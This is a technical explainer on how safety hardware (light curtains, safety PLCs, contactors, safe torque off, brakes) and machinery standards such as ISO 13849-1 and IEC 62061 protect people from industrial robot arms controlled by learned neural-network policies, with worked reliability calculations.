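# Hardware safety for robots run by learned policies: safe torque off, watchdogs and safety PLCs

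## What a robot's safety system is and where a learned policy sits

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves tools or workpieces with enough speed and force to injure a person. Its safety system is a separate set of sensors, logic and switches that stops the machine when someone comes too close or a part fails. Factories have long used such systems with arms that repeat programmed movements. Robot builders are now using neural networks to control the movements, so the same safety hardware has to protect people from a controller that nobody can fully check.

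A *learned policy* is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movement commands. Its behaviour comes from training rather than a programmer's instructions. The network can learn by copying recorded demonstrations (imitation learning) or by trial and error guided by a reward (reinforcement learning).

For example, a robot arm with six joints, bolted to a factory floor, might move parts from a conveyor to a tray. Fences close off three sides. A light curtain covers the fourth side, where workers change the trays. The curtain is a row of light beams between two posts.

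### From camera to motor

The policy running this arm could well be a vision-language-action model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a model as a network first trained on internet text and images, then trained further to output robot actions. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained one to move a chess king between named squares with a small 3D-printed arm. Their network takes two camera images, the joint positions, a written instruction and the current stage of the move. It outputs a batch of 50 joint targets, spaced at 15 per second. The arm carries out the first ten, and then the network computes a new batch from fresh inputs.

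These models send commands in batches because they run only a few times a second, while a robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. Kripner and Straka still had to run the real arm at a third of the speed of the demonstrations because the network took too long to respond.

A joint target is only a number, the angle that a joint should reach. A feedback loop in the robot's controller compares it with the measured angle and signals the motor drive to increase or decrease torque. The drive is the power electronics between the electricity supply and the motor. Its transistors switch current through the motor's windings to turn the joint. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing learned policies, describes how some policies output gripper positions instead, which the robot's control system converts into joint movements.

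Very little may separate the network from the motors. *π0.5* (2025) introduced the model that Kripner and Straka started from, and ran it on wheeled household robots with two arms. The model sent 50 targets per second straight to simple feedback loops, with no trajectory planner or collision check. If such a network outputs a target on the far side of someone's head, the motors drive towards it even though the head is in the way.

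### How a policy differs from a program

A conventional arm follows a path that somebody wrote or taught, but a learned policy has no stored path. Kripner and Straka point out that a motion planner would execute every chess move identically, so they had to add artificial variation to their simulated demonstrations. The π0.5 model generates each batch of movements by refining random numbers in ten steps, so the same camera image may produce different motions. Still, the trained chess policies varied less than the human operator did.

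The larger worry is an image unlike anything in the policy's training data. Training π0.5 on data from more homes made the robot better at picking up objects on request, but it improved faster with familiar kinds of object than with unfamiliar ones. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, warns that a model is incorrect where its training data leave out an important case. More data can make the problem worse, because common situations come to outweigh rare but real ones.

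Retraining then changes the behaviour again, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In simulation, one version of the chess policy succeeded in 29% of trials. A little more training raised this to 49% with the learning rate unchanged, or to 60% with the learning rate falling to zero. Quick checks on recorded data did not predict these differences well. Across networks trained on five different amounts of data, the error in predicted movements stayed between 22 and 24 millimetres, while success ranged from 8% to 48%.

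Trials are the remaining way to check a learned policy, but they cannot establish the level of safety that machinery requires. If a policy completes 1,000 runs without a dangerous movement, its true rate of dangerous movements could still be as high as about one in 330 runs, at the usual 95% confidence. Safety engineers count dangerous failures over millions of operating hours.

### The path that can only stop

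Industry gives the robot cell a second path to the motor, alongside the policy's, instead of proving the policy safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study by Siemens engineers, divides this second path into detection, evaluation and reaction.

In the example cell, a worker reaches through the light curtain for a tray. The worker's arm blocks a beam, and the curtain switches off its output signal (detection). A safety controller reads the change and cuts the current to two contactors (evaluation). A contactor is a heavy-duty switch that an electromagnet holds closed and that springs open without current. The two contactors sit one behind the other in the supply line, so the power goes off even if one has welded shut. The motors lose their supply and the joint brakes close (reaction). Many drives can achieve the same result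 electronically with a function called safe torque off. An emergency-stop button feeds the same controller, which opens the same contactors.

The electronics respond quickly. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, the curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the input circuit adds 4 to 10, and the safety controller's cycle takes 15 to 40. Stopping the machine takes much longer. *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), reports that one arm's main joints, at full load and full speed, turn between 17 and 63 degrees before stopping. The curtain therefore has to be far enough away that the arm stops before a hand can reach it.

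The second path does not pass through the cameras, the network or the feedback loops. It can only remove power, so it cannot pick up a part or correct a bad movement.

Engineers write down each such reaction as a *safety function*, an action of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. One safety function for the tray cell might be "when anything interrupts the light curtain, stop the arm, and allow no movement until a person resets the cell." A real cell has several, including door interlocks and perhaps a speed limit. Each must achieve a rating for how rarely it fails dangerously.

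The *safe state* is the condition the machine must reach when a safety function acts. For this arm, it means standing still with the motors unpowered and the brakes on. This state is *fail-passive* because it persists without power or computation. If the safety controller burns out, the contactors open and the arm ends up in the same state.

### Three ways to stop an arm

A safety system can also stop a robot without cutting the power at once. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories. The table shows what they mean on an arm from Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, according to the company's *Glossary* and support pages.

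| Stop category | Motor power | What the arm does | When this maker uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed at once | Every joint brakes as hard as it can, and the arm may leave its path | A safety limit exceeded, or a fault |
| 1 | Removed once the arm has stopped | Slows down along its path, then loses power | Emergency-stop button |
| 2 | Stays on | Slows down, then holds its position | Stop signal from a safeguard |

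Category 0 stops have the great advantage of depending on the least equipment, but DGUV notes that repeated use wears the brakes and so makes the arm less safe. *Stop Category*, a page in the manual of the Korean arm maker Rainbow Robotics, tells users to avoid these stops unless they have no alternative.

A category 1 stop reduces brake wear by slowing the arm with its own motors. This relies on drive electronics that, according to DGUV, are not normally suited to safety functions. If they fail during the stop, the arm may coast or even speed up. A safety-rated timer therefore cuts the power after a fixed interval, whether or not the arm has slowed down. Newer controllers also monitor the deceleration.

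A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so something has to verify that the arm stays still. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop. Category 2 is acceptable on an arm because the system can still cut the power if the electronics holding the arm in place fail.

Stops are also classified by what triggers them, independently of their category. A safeguard such as the light curtain triggers a *protective stop* automatically, while a person triggers an *emergency stop* by pressing a button. The 2025 edition of ISO's industrial robot standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, has separate clauses for these two stops and for the normal stop at the end of a job. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

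In *Safety-rated Stop Function*, the arm maker Doosan Robotics tells users to treat the emergency stop button as a complementary measure, not as a safeguard. The button only helps if somebody sees the danger and presses it in time, and the person in danger may be unable to reach it.

According to DGUV, releasing an emergency-stop button must not restart the arm; someone has to give a separate start command. In the Siemens cell, the stop stays latched until an operator has cleared the curtain and acknowledged the event. OSHA makes one exception for an arm in a monitored standstill, which may resume by itself once the sensors confirm that the space is empty. The arm will not respond to joint targets that a learned policy sends during any of these stops.

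### Why industry keeps the two paths apart

This separation is older than learned policies. According to DGUV, the program that runs production does not normally meet safety requirements, so the robot needs an independent, two-channel protection system above that program. OSHA observes that robot programs are often complex, with some movements so infrequent that they surprise workers. Even with ordinary programs, engineers therefore had good reason not to rely on the main controller for safety.

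Nobody can list all the ways a network with billions of parameters might go wrong, but engineers can list, measure and test for the failure modes of a light curtain, a safety controller and two contactors. Keeping the safety path separate from the policy's control path therefore makes safety easier to prove. An injury of the kind the curtain guards against then requires both that the arm moves dangerously while a person is there and that the safety path fails to stop it. If the second failure is rare enough, it doesn't matter how often the first happens or what form it takes. This lets a factory use a policy that nobody has certified, and retrain it without certifying the new version.

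The ISO/IEC report sorts uses of AI into levels. Level D covers AI that is not part of a safety function and is segregated well enough that it cannot affect one. A learned policy in the tray cell seems to be a clear example of Level D.

The main controller is allowed to be "wrong in any way" on a given day, but how often it is wrong over a year matters too. The report's Level C covers AI outside the safety function that still affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. A policy that keeps running into its speed limit would fit this description. Each hard stop wears the brakes a little, so a bad enough policy can slowly degrade the equipment that protects people from it.

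The lack of a programmed path also affects the layout of the cell. An engineer laying out a cell for a programmed arm knows which space the arm will use. With a learned policy, it is prudent to assume that the arm may go anywhere its limiting devices allow, at full speed and with its heaviest load. This assumption requires a larger fenced area or a slower arm. OSHA defines limiting devices as independent of the control program, so they work as well with a neural network as with a script.

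### Two conditions

All of this rests on two assumptions. The first is that stopping is always safe. This is very nearly true for an arm on a fixed base, but only because designers have made it so. The brakes have to hold the arm up against gravity. A gripper that opens when it loses power will drop what it is carrying, and OSHA warns that pressure lost from a burst hydraulic line can let an arm fall on a worker. An arm that stops with someone's hand trapped underneath will stay there, and the ISO standard has a clause on moving a robot without drive power. Engineers can deal with each of these cases in advance, and cutting the power is then the right response to almost any fault. But a robot that has to balance falls over without power, so cutting the power is the wrong response for it.

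The other assumption is that the system can detect the hazard without understanding the task. A light curtain reacts to any interruption, whether from a hand, a trolley or a falling box, and engineers can test it thoroughly because it is so simple. This works as long as the danger is a person being near a moving arm. It works less well where people and robots have to share a space, because the curtain would trip constantly, so such cells rely on speed and force limits instead.

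The safety path does not work at all when the danger lies in what the robot is doing with the object in its gripper. In Kripner and Straka's simulated trials, the best-trained policies knocked the king over about a third of the time. Knocking over a chess piece is harmless, but the same clumsy grasp on an open bottle of acid could burn someone nearby. The safety path would detect no broken beam, excess speed or electrical fault. To catch the mistake, a sensor would have to recognise the bottle and detect whether it was the right way up.

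## How a safety function earns a rating

The light curtain, safety controller and contactors in the tray cell protect people only if they work when somebody reaches in. Engineers therefore rate each safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. The usual procedure for machinery is in ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (current edition 2023). Its five ratings, called *performance levels* (PL), run from a (lowest) to e (highest). An engineer first determines the level the risk requires, then designs the hardware and calculates the level it achieves.

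The rating applies to the whole chain of equipment that performs the function. According to *ISO 13849-1:2023*, a guide from the US standards institute ANSI, the chain starts where the safety input arises and ends at the output of the power switch, such as the main contacts of a contactor. In the tray cell, the chain runs from the light beams to those contacts.

BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents the safety function from operating when required, or makes it less likely to operate. A contactor that welds shut has failed dangerously. If its coil burns out instead, the contacts spring open and the arm stops. This interrupts production but hurts nobody, so the calculation excludes it.

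Each level corresponds to a range of *PFHD*, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The table gives the ranges from Lundteigen (2026), *Machine safety*, a set of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The last column shows the equivalent *safety integrity level* (SIL), the rating in a parallel standard, IEC 62061.

| PL | PFHD (per hour) | Average time between dangerous failures, at least | SIL |
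|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 3 |

### Choosing the required level

The required level depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people come near it, and whether they could get out of the way. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from a German maker of safety equipment, divides each of these factors into two grades. An injury is slight if it normally heals, and serious if it is permanent or fatal. In the standard's branching graph, a slight injury starts at PL a and a serious one at PL c. Frequent or long exposure raises the level by one, and so does having little chance of escape.

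Lundteigen gives the example of a circular saw behind a door. The blade can kill, and workers open the door from time to time to clear metal shavings, which counts as frequent exposure. But they can see the blade clearly and have room to step back. The function that stops the saw when the door opens therefore needs PL d.

The chance of escape is the hardest of these to judge, so the 2023 edition added a scoring table for it. The table covers the user's training, the machine's speed, the room to escape, how easily a person can notice the hazard, and how complex the work is. One answer in the worst column, such as high-speed movement, is enough to rule out escape, as are three in the middle column.

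In the tray cell, workers reach in all day and a fast arm could fracture a skull, so this method gives PL e. On a slower arm, the required level might depend on the controller. Workers get to know the path of a programmed arm, but an arm run by a learned policy may move differently each time, which makes the hazard harder to notice in time. A policy could therefore raise the required level even though it is outside the safety function. ISO acknowledges that results vary between assessors because the criteria are subjective. For industrial robots, the robot standard sets some required levels, and those take precedence.

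### Designing hardware that reaches it

The level a safety function achieves depends on how its hardware is laid out, how reliable the parts are, how well the system detects its own faults, and what protects it from a single event that would disable everything.

ISO 13849-1 allows five layouts, called categories, each built from one or two *channels*. A channel is a set of parts that can carry out the function by itself. Categories B and 1 have one channel, and Category 1 also requires components with a good track record. Category 2 adds equipment that tests the single channel at intervals. Category 3 has two channels, so the function still works after any one fault. Category 4 also has two, with checks thorough enough that undetected faults are unlikely to build up until both channels fail.

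The measure of reliability is each channel's *mean time to dangerous failure* (MTTFD). An MTTFD of 50 years means that about 2% of such channels fail dangerously each year. Every part may still need replacing after ten years, because MTTFD describes a failure rate rather than a lifespan.

*Diagnostic coverage* (DC) is the share of dangerous failures, measured by rate, that the system detects by itself. For example, a contactor can carry an extra contact that moves with the main ones. If the extra contact shows that the main ones stayed closed after the safety controller switched the contactor off, the controller blocks the next start. Coverage below 60% counts as none, 60 to 90% as low, 90 to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

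Lundteigen's notes give the level that each combination can reach:

| Category | Diagnostic coverage | MTTFD 3–10 years | MTTFD 10–30 years | MTTFD 30–100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | none | a | b | – |
| 1 | none | – | – | c |
| 2 | low | a | b | c |
| 2 | medium | b | c | d |
| 3 | low | b | c | d |
| 3 | medium | c | d | d |
| 4 | high | – | – | e |

A designer cannot reach the higher levels in this table with one very reliable component alone, because those levels also require redundancy and testing. The standard ensures this by capping the MTTFD of a channel at 100 years, or 2,500 years in Category 4, according to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report with alternative formulas for PFHD.

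Redundancy has a weakness of its own, the *common-cause failure*. A voltage surge or an overheated cabinet can disable both channels together. The designer has to score at least 65 points on a checklist of countermeasures, such as keeping the two channels' cables apart. The effect on PFHD is large. For two redundant parts, Lundteigen gives the formula

PFHD = ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ

where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures in each part, T is the time between inspections, and β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause. In one of the examples, each of two contactors has a λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and β is 10%. With yearly inspections, independent failures of both contactors contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Shared causes contribute 5 × 10⁻⁸, more than 25 times as much.

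### Parts that wear out with use

Contactors and switches wear with every operation, so their manufacturers state a number of cycles instead of a time. *B10D* is the number of cycles by which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously. For a part that operates n times a year,

MTTFD = B10D ÷ (0.1 × n)

The 0.1 is there because only a tenth of the parts have failed by that point.

Lundteigen applies this to a contactor with a B10D of two million cycles. If it operates once a day, its MTTFD is about 55,000 years. If it operates once a minute for 16 hours a day, its MTTFD is 57 years. The formula relies on a constant failure rate, which is a fair approximation only until heavy wear sets in, so maintenance staff have to replace the contactor after two million cycles. At the higher rate, that takes 5.7 years.

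Frequent stops wear out the contactors as well as the brakes. If a retrained policy causes ten times as many stops, the contactors' calculated failure rate rises tenfold and they need replacing ten times as often. An engineer who rates the cell should estimate the number of stops on the high side, and someone should count the actual stops.

### The parallel IEC standards

A machine builder may use IEC 62061 instead of ISO 13849-1. Both standards rate a safety function by its PFHD, so their ratings convert easily, but IEC 62061 determines the required level by adding up scores. For the saw, Lundteigen scores exposure at 4, the probability of the hazardous event at 3 and the difficulty of avoiding it at 3. For the most severe class of injury, a total of 10 requires SIL 2, which matches the PL d from ISO 13849-1.

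If a machine's builder cannot predict how its controller will behave, as may be the case with a learned policy, the cautious probability score is 5 ("very high") rather than 3 ("possible"). That would raise the saw's total to 12 and the requirement to SIL 3.

IEC 62061 does not restrict designers to five layouts, but it requires more redundancy when a smaller share of a part's failures are safe or detected. If 85% of a contactor's failures are safe or detected, it can reach only SIL 1 on its own, but a pair can reach SIL 2.

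IEC 62061 and the safety electronics that machine builders buy both depend on IEC 61508, a standard for safety electronics in any industry. IEC 62061 does not cover the design of complex programmable electronics (IEC, 2026). The manufacturer of a safety controller therefore has it certified to IEC 61508, and the machine builder copies the PFHD from the controller's data sheet.

All three standards have changed recently or are about to:

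- **ISO 13849-1.** The 2023 edition treats a safety function as a chain of subsystems and adds a chapter on software. Pilz reports that the 2015 edition remains valid in the EU until 15 May 2027 on paper, but that a new machinery law will shorten this in practice.
- **IEC 62061.** The current text, from March 2026, combines the 2021 edition with two amendments. The 2021 edition extended the standard to non-electrical equipment and required independent checks of software.
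- **IEC 61508.** The edition in force dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. IEC (2026) lists a clarification about artificial intelligence among the changes, but for requirements the new text goes no further than hazard analysis and references to outside guidance.

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 robot standard already follows the newer editions of the two machinery standards.

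### A worked example: an emergency stop

Ding and colleagues report a calculation that Siemens published for an emergency stop made up of a button, a safety PLC and two contactors. A safety PLC is a programmable industrial controller with redundant, self-checking hardware. Each part of the emergency stop has two channels and at least 99% diagnostic coverage.

| Subsystem | PFHD by ISO 13849-1 | PFHD by IEC 62061 |
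|---|---|---|
| Detection (button) | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation (safety PLC) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The values are added because a dangerous failure of any one subsystem defeats the function. The total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour means an average of about one dangerous failure a year across 15,500 machines running continuously. This rate is better than PL e requires, and there is no higher level, so the function is rated PL e.

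The safety PLC contributes two thirds of the total, with 2 × 10⁻⁹ each from its processor and output module and 1 × 10⁻⁹ from its input module. The contactors, the only parts that switch heavy currents, contribute just a fifth.

The methods disagree most about the contactors and the button, and their assumptions seem to explain why. The simplified ISO method sets the share of common-cause failures at 2%, while the IEC calculation used 10%. The IEC figure for the contactors is five times the ISO figure, so nearly all of their remaining risk probably comes from shared causes. For the button, the ISO figure is higher. It is almost exactly 2% of the failure rate at the 2,500-year cap, which suggests that the button was more reliable than the cap allowed the method to count. Uncertainty of this size is normal, and the second digit of a PFHD means little. Both methods lead to the top rating.

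### Random failures and systematic failures

These numbers all describe *random hardware failures*. Nobody can predict when a particular transistor will burn out, but many thousands of identical transistors burn out at a fairly steady rate that engineers can measure. According to the 2026 ISO report, its PFHD calculation includes only random hardware failures.

A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or installation. For example, an engineer may mount the light curtain too close to the arm, or a programmer may get the reset logic wrong. The fault is present from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Redundancy does not help if two controllers run the same faulty program, because both will fail in the same way.

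Choosing the wrong safe state is also a systematic fault, and a safety function can have this fault despite a good PFHD. A pair of contactors at PL e would very reliably cut the power to a walking robot, but losing power would make the robot fall over. The ISO 13849-1 committee based most of the standard on stationary factory machines and did not consider whether mobile machines have special requirements.

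Mistakes have no failure rate that anyone can look up, so the standards regulate how people work. For software, IEC 62061 requires a defined development process with written requirements, modular design, testing, documentation and change control. IEC 61508 grades the outcome as *systematic capability*, meaning how far one can trust a component to be free of design faults at a given SIL. This grade is a judgement about methods, and it is hard to prove that a particular set of methods leads to a particular failure rate. Lundteigen suspects that machinery standards stop at SIL 3 because human error would make anything higher difficult to achieve.

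A wrong output from a learned policy is a systematic failure. If the arm in the tray cell swings at a worker because the network mistakes a reflective jacket for a tray, the fault lies in the network's weights, the numbers that training produced, rather than in a broken component. Every robot with those weights has the same fault, and a second computer running the same network would not catch it. The random numbers that some policies use are also part of the design and are unrelated to parts wearing out.

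The policy has no PFHD because the network can be wrong even when the computer running it is in perfect condition. The computer's random failure rate only measures how often the computer breaks. The rules for software don't fit the policy well either, because a reviewer can't match individual weights to written requirements the way they can check reset logic line by line.

### Measuring the policy's failure rate instead

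A factory could reasonably try to measure how often the network makes dangerous movements by running the robot and counting them. Strange images reach the network at unpredictable times, so the dangerous movements they cause must also occur at some average rate, and the cause of a failure makes no difference to the person it injures. IEC 61508 accepts a version of this argument for components that are "proven in use", meaning that they have a long enough record of operation without dangerous failures. This approach is difficult because the record has to be so long.

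If dangerous movements occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test must be long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

The upper limit for PL d and SIL 2 is 10⁻⁶ per hour. Showing by testing that a safety function meets it would take 3 million hours without a dangerous movement, or about 340 years. PL e would take ten times as long. If one dangerous movement occurs, the total for PL d rises to 4.7 million hours. IEC 61508 has a table of such test times, and Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* works through the arithmetic.

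A fleet of a thousand robots working day and night would accumulate 3 million hours in about four months. A large operator could do that, but the result would be less useful than it seems, for several reasons.

The test result would apply only to the version of the policy that the operator tested. The operator would have to start the test again after every retraining, since even a little extra training can change a policy's behaviour a great deal, as it did with the chess policy. The conditions would also have to stay the same, because new trays, different lighting or new workers might produce images that the test never included. Simulation can supply test hours much faster, but only for situations that its programmers thought of.

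Someone would also have to recognise every dangerous movement. Most would hit nothing and leave no trace, and missing a few would invalidate the result. The robots would still need a safety path throughout the test to protect people working near an unproven policy.

A policy would also be unlikely to pass. One that computes a new batch of movements every second produces 3,600 batches an hour. To stay below the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, fewer than one batch in 3.6 billion could be dangerous, so an accuracy of 99% per decision is far too low.

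The safety chain's rating does not depend on how the policy behaves, as long as stops are no more frequent than the engineer assumed.

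## How safe torque off cuts motor torque at the drive

The tray cell's safety chain ends in a pair of contactors that disconnect the arm's drives from the supply. *Safe torque off* (STO), the electronic alternative, leaves the supply connected but blocks the signals that switch the drive's transistors, so the motor cannot produce torque.

### How six transistors turn a motor

A typical robot motor has three windings. The drive sends a current through each winding, and each current rises and falls slightly later than the one before. Together the currents create a rotating magnetic field, which the rotor follows.

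*Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a report from the German accident insurers' research institute, describes how a drive makes these currents. A rectifier turns the mains supply into direct current, and a capacitor smooths it and stores energy. The final stage, the inverter, has six transistors in three pairs, one pair for each winding. The upper transistor connects the winding to the positive side of the supply, and the lower one connects it to the negative side. Current flows only when an upper transistor in one pair and a lower transistor in another conduct together. A processor switches the transistors on and off in rapid pulses and varies the length of the pulses to shape the currents.

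The motor stops turning without this switching pattern. The pattern is so complex that Werner and colleagues rule out interference or a broken transistor producing it by chance. A transistor that sticks on while the motor is running short-circuits the direct-current supply and typically blows a fuse. Faults in the processor or its inputs are more dangerous because they can produce a valid pattern at the wrong time.

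A bad joint target from a learned policy has the same effect. IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for safety functions in drives, sets no requirements for whether the commands to a drive are valid (IEC, *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems*, 2016, scope). STO works in either case because it blocks every pattern.

### Two channels that block the pulses

The pulses have to cross an insulating barrier between the low-voltage processor and the high-voltage transistors. In many drives, they do this through optocouplers, components that transmit a signal as light. If an optocoupler loses its supply voltage, it stops passing pulses, even if the processor keeps sending them.

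One STO channel can therefore cut the supply to the three optocouplers for the upper transistors, while a second, independent channel does the same for the lower three. Either channel alone can stop the motor because current must pass through both an upper and a lower transistor. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)*, a page from a drive maker's manual, describes the same division into upper and lower transistors.

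Texas Instruments' *Implementing STO functionality with diagnostic and monitoring for industrial motor drives* (2019) presents a circuit that acts on the gate drivers instead. These chips amplify the pulses so that they can switch the transistors. Each chip has one power supply on the processor's side of the barrier and another on the transistor's side, and each STO channel cuts one of these supplies. In tests, the gate drivers signalled the loss of supply 2.8 milliseconds after the first channel's input switched off, and 7.6 milliseconds after the second's.

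The motor can run only while the safety controller keeps 24 volts on both inputs. A cut cable or a dead safety controller therefore also stops it, which makes STO fail-passive. Kollmorgen's manual page *STO (Safe Torque Off)* specifies that the motor loses power within 10 milliseconds after an input drops to zero or its wire breaks.

### Finding a dead channel

If one channel fails so that it can no longer switch off, the other still stops the motor and nobody notices a problem. The system therefore has to detect this fault before the second channel fails too.

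Test pulses detect faults that would prevent safe torque off from cutting torque. In the Texas Instruments design, the safety controller regularly interrupts the 24-volt signal, too briefly to stop the motor, and the drive's processor checks that each interruption arrives. If the component that carries the signal across the isolation barrier has stuck on, the interruption does not arrive. The processor also sends a test pulse to the switch that cuts the gate drivers' supply, and reads back whether the switch opened. The opposite faults, such as a switch that will not close, are noticeable because they stop the motor.

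Drives also compare the two inputs. Kollmorgen's reports a fault if they disagree for more than 100 milliseconds.

Some drives cannot test a channel without interrupting the machine's work. For these drives, IEC 61800-5-2 accepts at most a year between tests for PL d, three months for PL e in Category 3, and a day for PL e in Category 4, according to Werner and colleagues. The machine's control system must request the test automatically and block further operation if the test is overdue. A robot that works around the clock may therefore need a planned daily stop.

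A wiring fault can also defeat the redundancy. If the two STO wires touch, a single safety output stuck at 24 volts can keep both inputs live. Schneider Electric requires protected cables unless another device detects such short circuits. *The Safe torque off function*, a chapter in an ABB drive manual, instructs the technician to open one channel at a time during commissioning to check that the drive detects the mismatch between channels.

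### Comparison with contactors

Opening a contactor in the supply line does not remove torque immediately, because the drive's capacitor is still charged. IMPO's *Motor Drive Safe Torque Off Improves Equipment Safety*, a trade-magazine article, reports that the capacitor can take several seconds or longer to discharge. Some drives also power their processor from this stored energy, which lets them brake the motor after a power cut, but a faulty processor could use it to keep driving the motor. A contactor between the drive and the motor avoids this delay but switches more slowly than transistors.

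When a supply contactor closes again, the drive's empty capacitor draws a surge of current that can damage the contacts, and the robot has to wait while the capacitor recharges. STO has no moving contacts and leaves the capacitor charged, so frequent stops wear only the brakes.

The two methods can reach the same rating. The testing body TÜV SÜD assessed the dual-channel design as generally suitable for SIL 3 and PL e, according to Texas Instruments (2017). Aerotech states a PFHD below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for its STO function, which is in the same range as the PFHD of the contactors in the Siemens emergency stop.

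These ratings do not apply to a drive's ordinary "enable" input, even though it also stops the pulses. Its signal goes through the processor in a single channel, so Werner and colleagues rate it at PL b at most. A builder whose drives lack STO still needs contactors or another external way to remove power.

### Coasting, falling and live terminals

STO removes torque but does not brake the motor. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes STO's purpose as preventing an unintended start rather than stopping a motor. A motor already turning when STO acts will coast until friction, a brake or an obstacle stops it.

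STO does not isolate the circuit electrically either. The motor terminals may still carry a dangerous voltage, so anyone repairing the drive has to disconnect it with an isolating switch. Contactors are not generally suitable because the gap between their open contacts may be too small.

Gravity is the more immediate problem for an arm. A drive cannot hold up a load while STO is active, so arms have spring-applied brakes in their joints. Springs press a friction lining against a disc, and an electromagnet pulls the lining away while current flows. The brake closes when the power fails, but this takes time.

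Suppose the brake grips 100 milliseconds after the torque disappears. A load that starts from rest and falls freely drops

d = ½gt² = ½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.049 m

or about 5 centimetres. By then it is moving at about 1 metre per second, so it travels a little further while the brake stops it. In a real joint, friction and the inertia of the motor and gears slow the fall. The delay matters a great deal because the distance grows with its square: a brake that took 200 milliseconds would allow a drop of about 20 centimetres.

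In a planned stop, the drive can prevent the drop by holding the load until the brake has closed, then removing torque. A failed drive cannot do this, so the engineer should allow for the drop when deciding where people may put their hands.

The brake needs its own tests because motor brakes generally have no reliable signal showing whether they are open or closed. Werner and colleagues recommend running the motor against the closed brake at 1.3 times the largest load torque. The brake passes if the joint stays in place. An information sheet reproduced in their report calls for such a test at least every eight hours or once a shift on some vertical machine axes that people reach under.

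A brake that holds a stationary load may still be slow to stop a moving one, for example because its lining has hardened. Werner and colleagues therefore also recommend measuring the stopping distance at least once a year. German test rules for emergency brakes on linear axes require a million operations under a static load but only 2,000 under a moving load. If a robot's brakes were tested only to that standard, a policy that triggered ten hard stops a day would reach 2,000 in less than seven months.

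### A jerk from two failed transistors

STO blocks the signals to the transistors, so it cannot turn off a transistor that has failed and conducts without a signal. One such failure has no effect on a stationary motor, because the current has no complete path. If an upper transistor in one pair and a lower transistor in another both fail this way, a steady current flows through the windings. The current creates a magnetic field that does not rotate, so a rotor with permanent magnets jerks into line with the field and then stops.

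The size of the jerk depends on the motor's number of pole pairs, p. A pole pair is one north and one south pole on the rotor. The rotor has p equivalent positions in each turn, spaced 360°/p apart, so it is never more than half that angle from the nearest one:

largest jerk at the motor = 180° ÷ p

This agrees with the limits Schneider Electric publishes, which are 60° for motors with three pole pairs and 45° for those with four.

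A motor with ten pole pairs can jerk by up to 18°, but a gearbox reduces the movement at the joint. With the 100:1 gearing of a typical industrial arm, the joint turns by at most 0.18°, which moves a point half a metre away by 1.6 millimetres. Many legged robots use gearing of about 6:1, so the same motor can turn the joint by 3° and move that point by 26 millimetres, enough to trap a finger.

Both transistors have to fail for this to happen, so it should be rare. Werner and colleagues still advise checking whether each application can tolerate a jerk. Their example is a milling machine on which a worker clamps the tool by hand. Even a small movement could injure the worker's fingers, so this machine may need an additional brake.

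### The other safety functions in a drive

IEC 61800-5-2 defines 17 functions, and STO is the simplest. The standard calls them *safety sub-functions* because a drive performs only part of a chain that usually begins at a sensor. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches the three stopping functions to stop categories 0, 1 and 2. The table adds the other functions that matter most for robots.

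| Function | What it does or monitors | Stop category |
|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | Blocks torque, without monitoring movement | 0 |
| Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Slows the motor, then applies STO; monitors the deceleration or only the time | 1 |
| Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Slows the motor in the same way, then applies SOS | 2 |
| Safe operating stop (SOS) | Monitors whether the powered motor stays where it stopped | Final state of a category 2 stop; movement triggers STO |
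| Safely limited speed (SLS) | Monitors speed against a limit | None of its own; exceeding the limit triggers a stop |
| Safely limited position (SLP) | Monitors position against one or more limits | None of its own; reaching a limit triggers STO or SOS |
| Safely limited torque (SLT) | Monitors torque against a limit | None of its own; exceeding the limit triggers a stop |
| Safe brake control (SBC) | Switches an external brake through a safe output | None of its own; often used with STO or SS1 |

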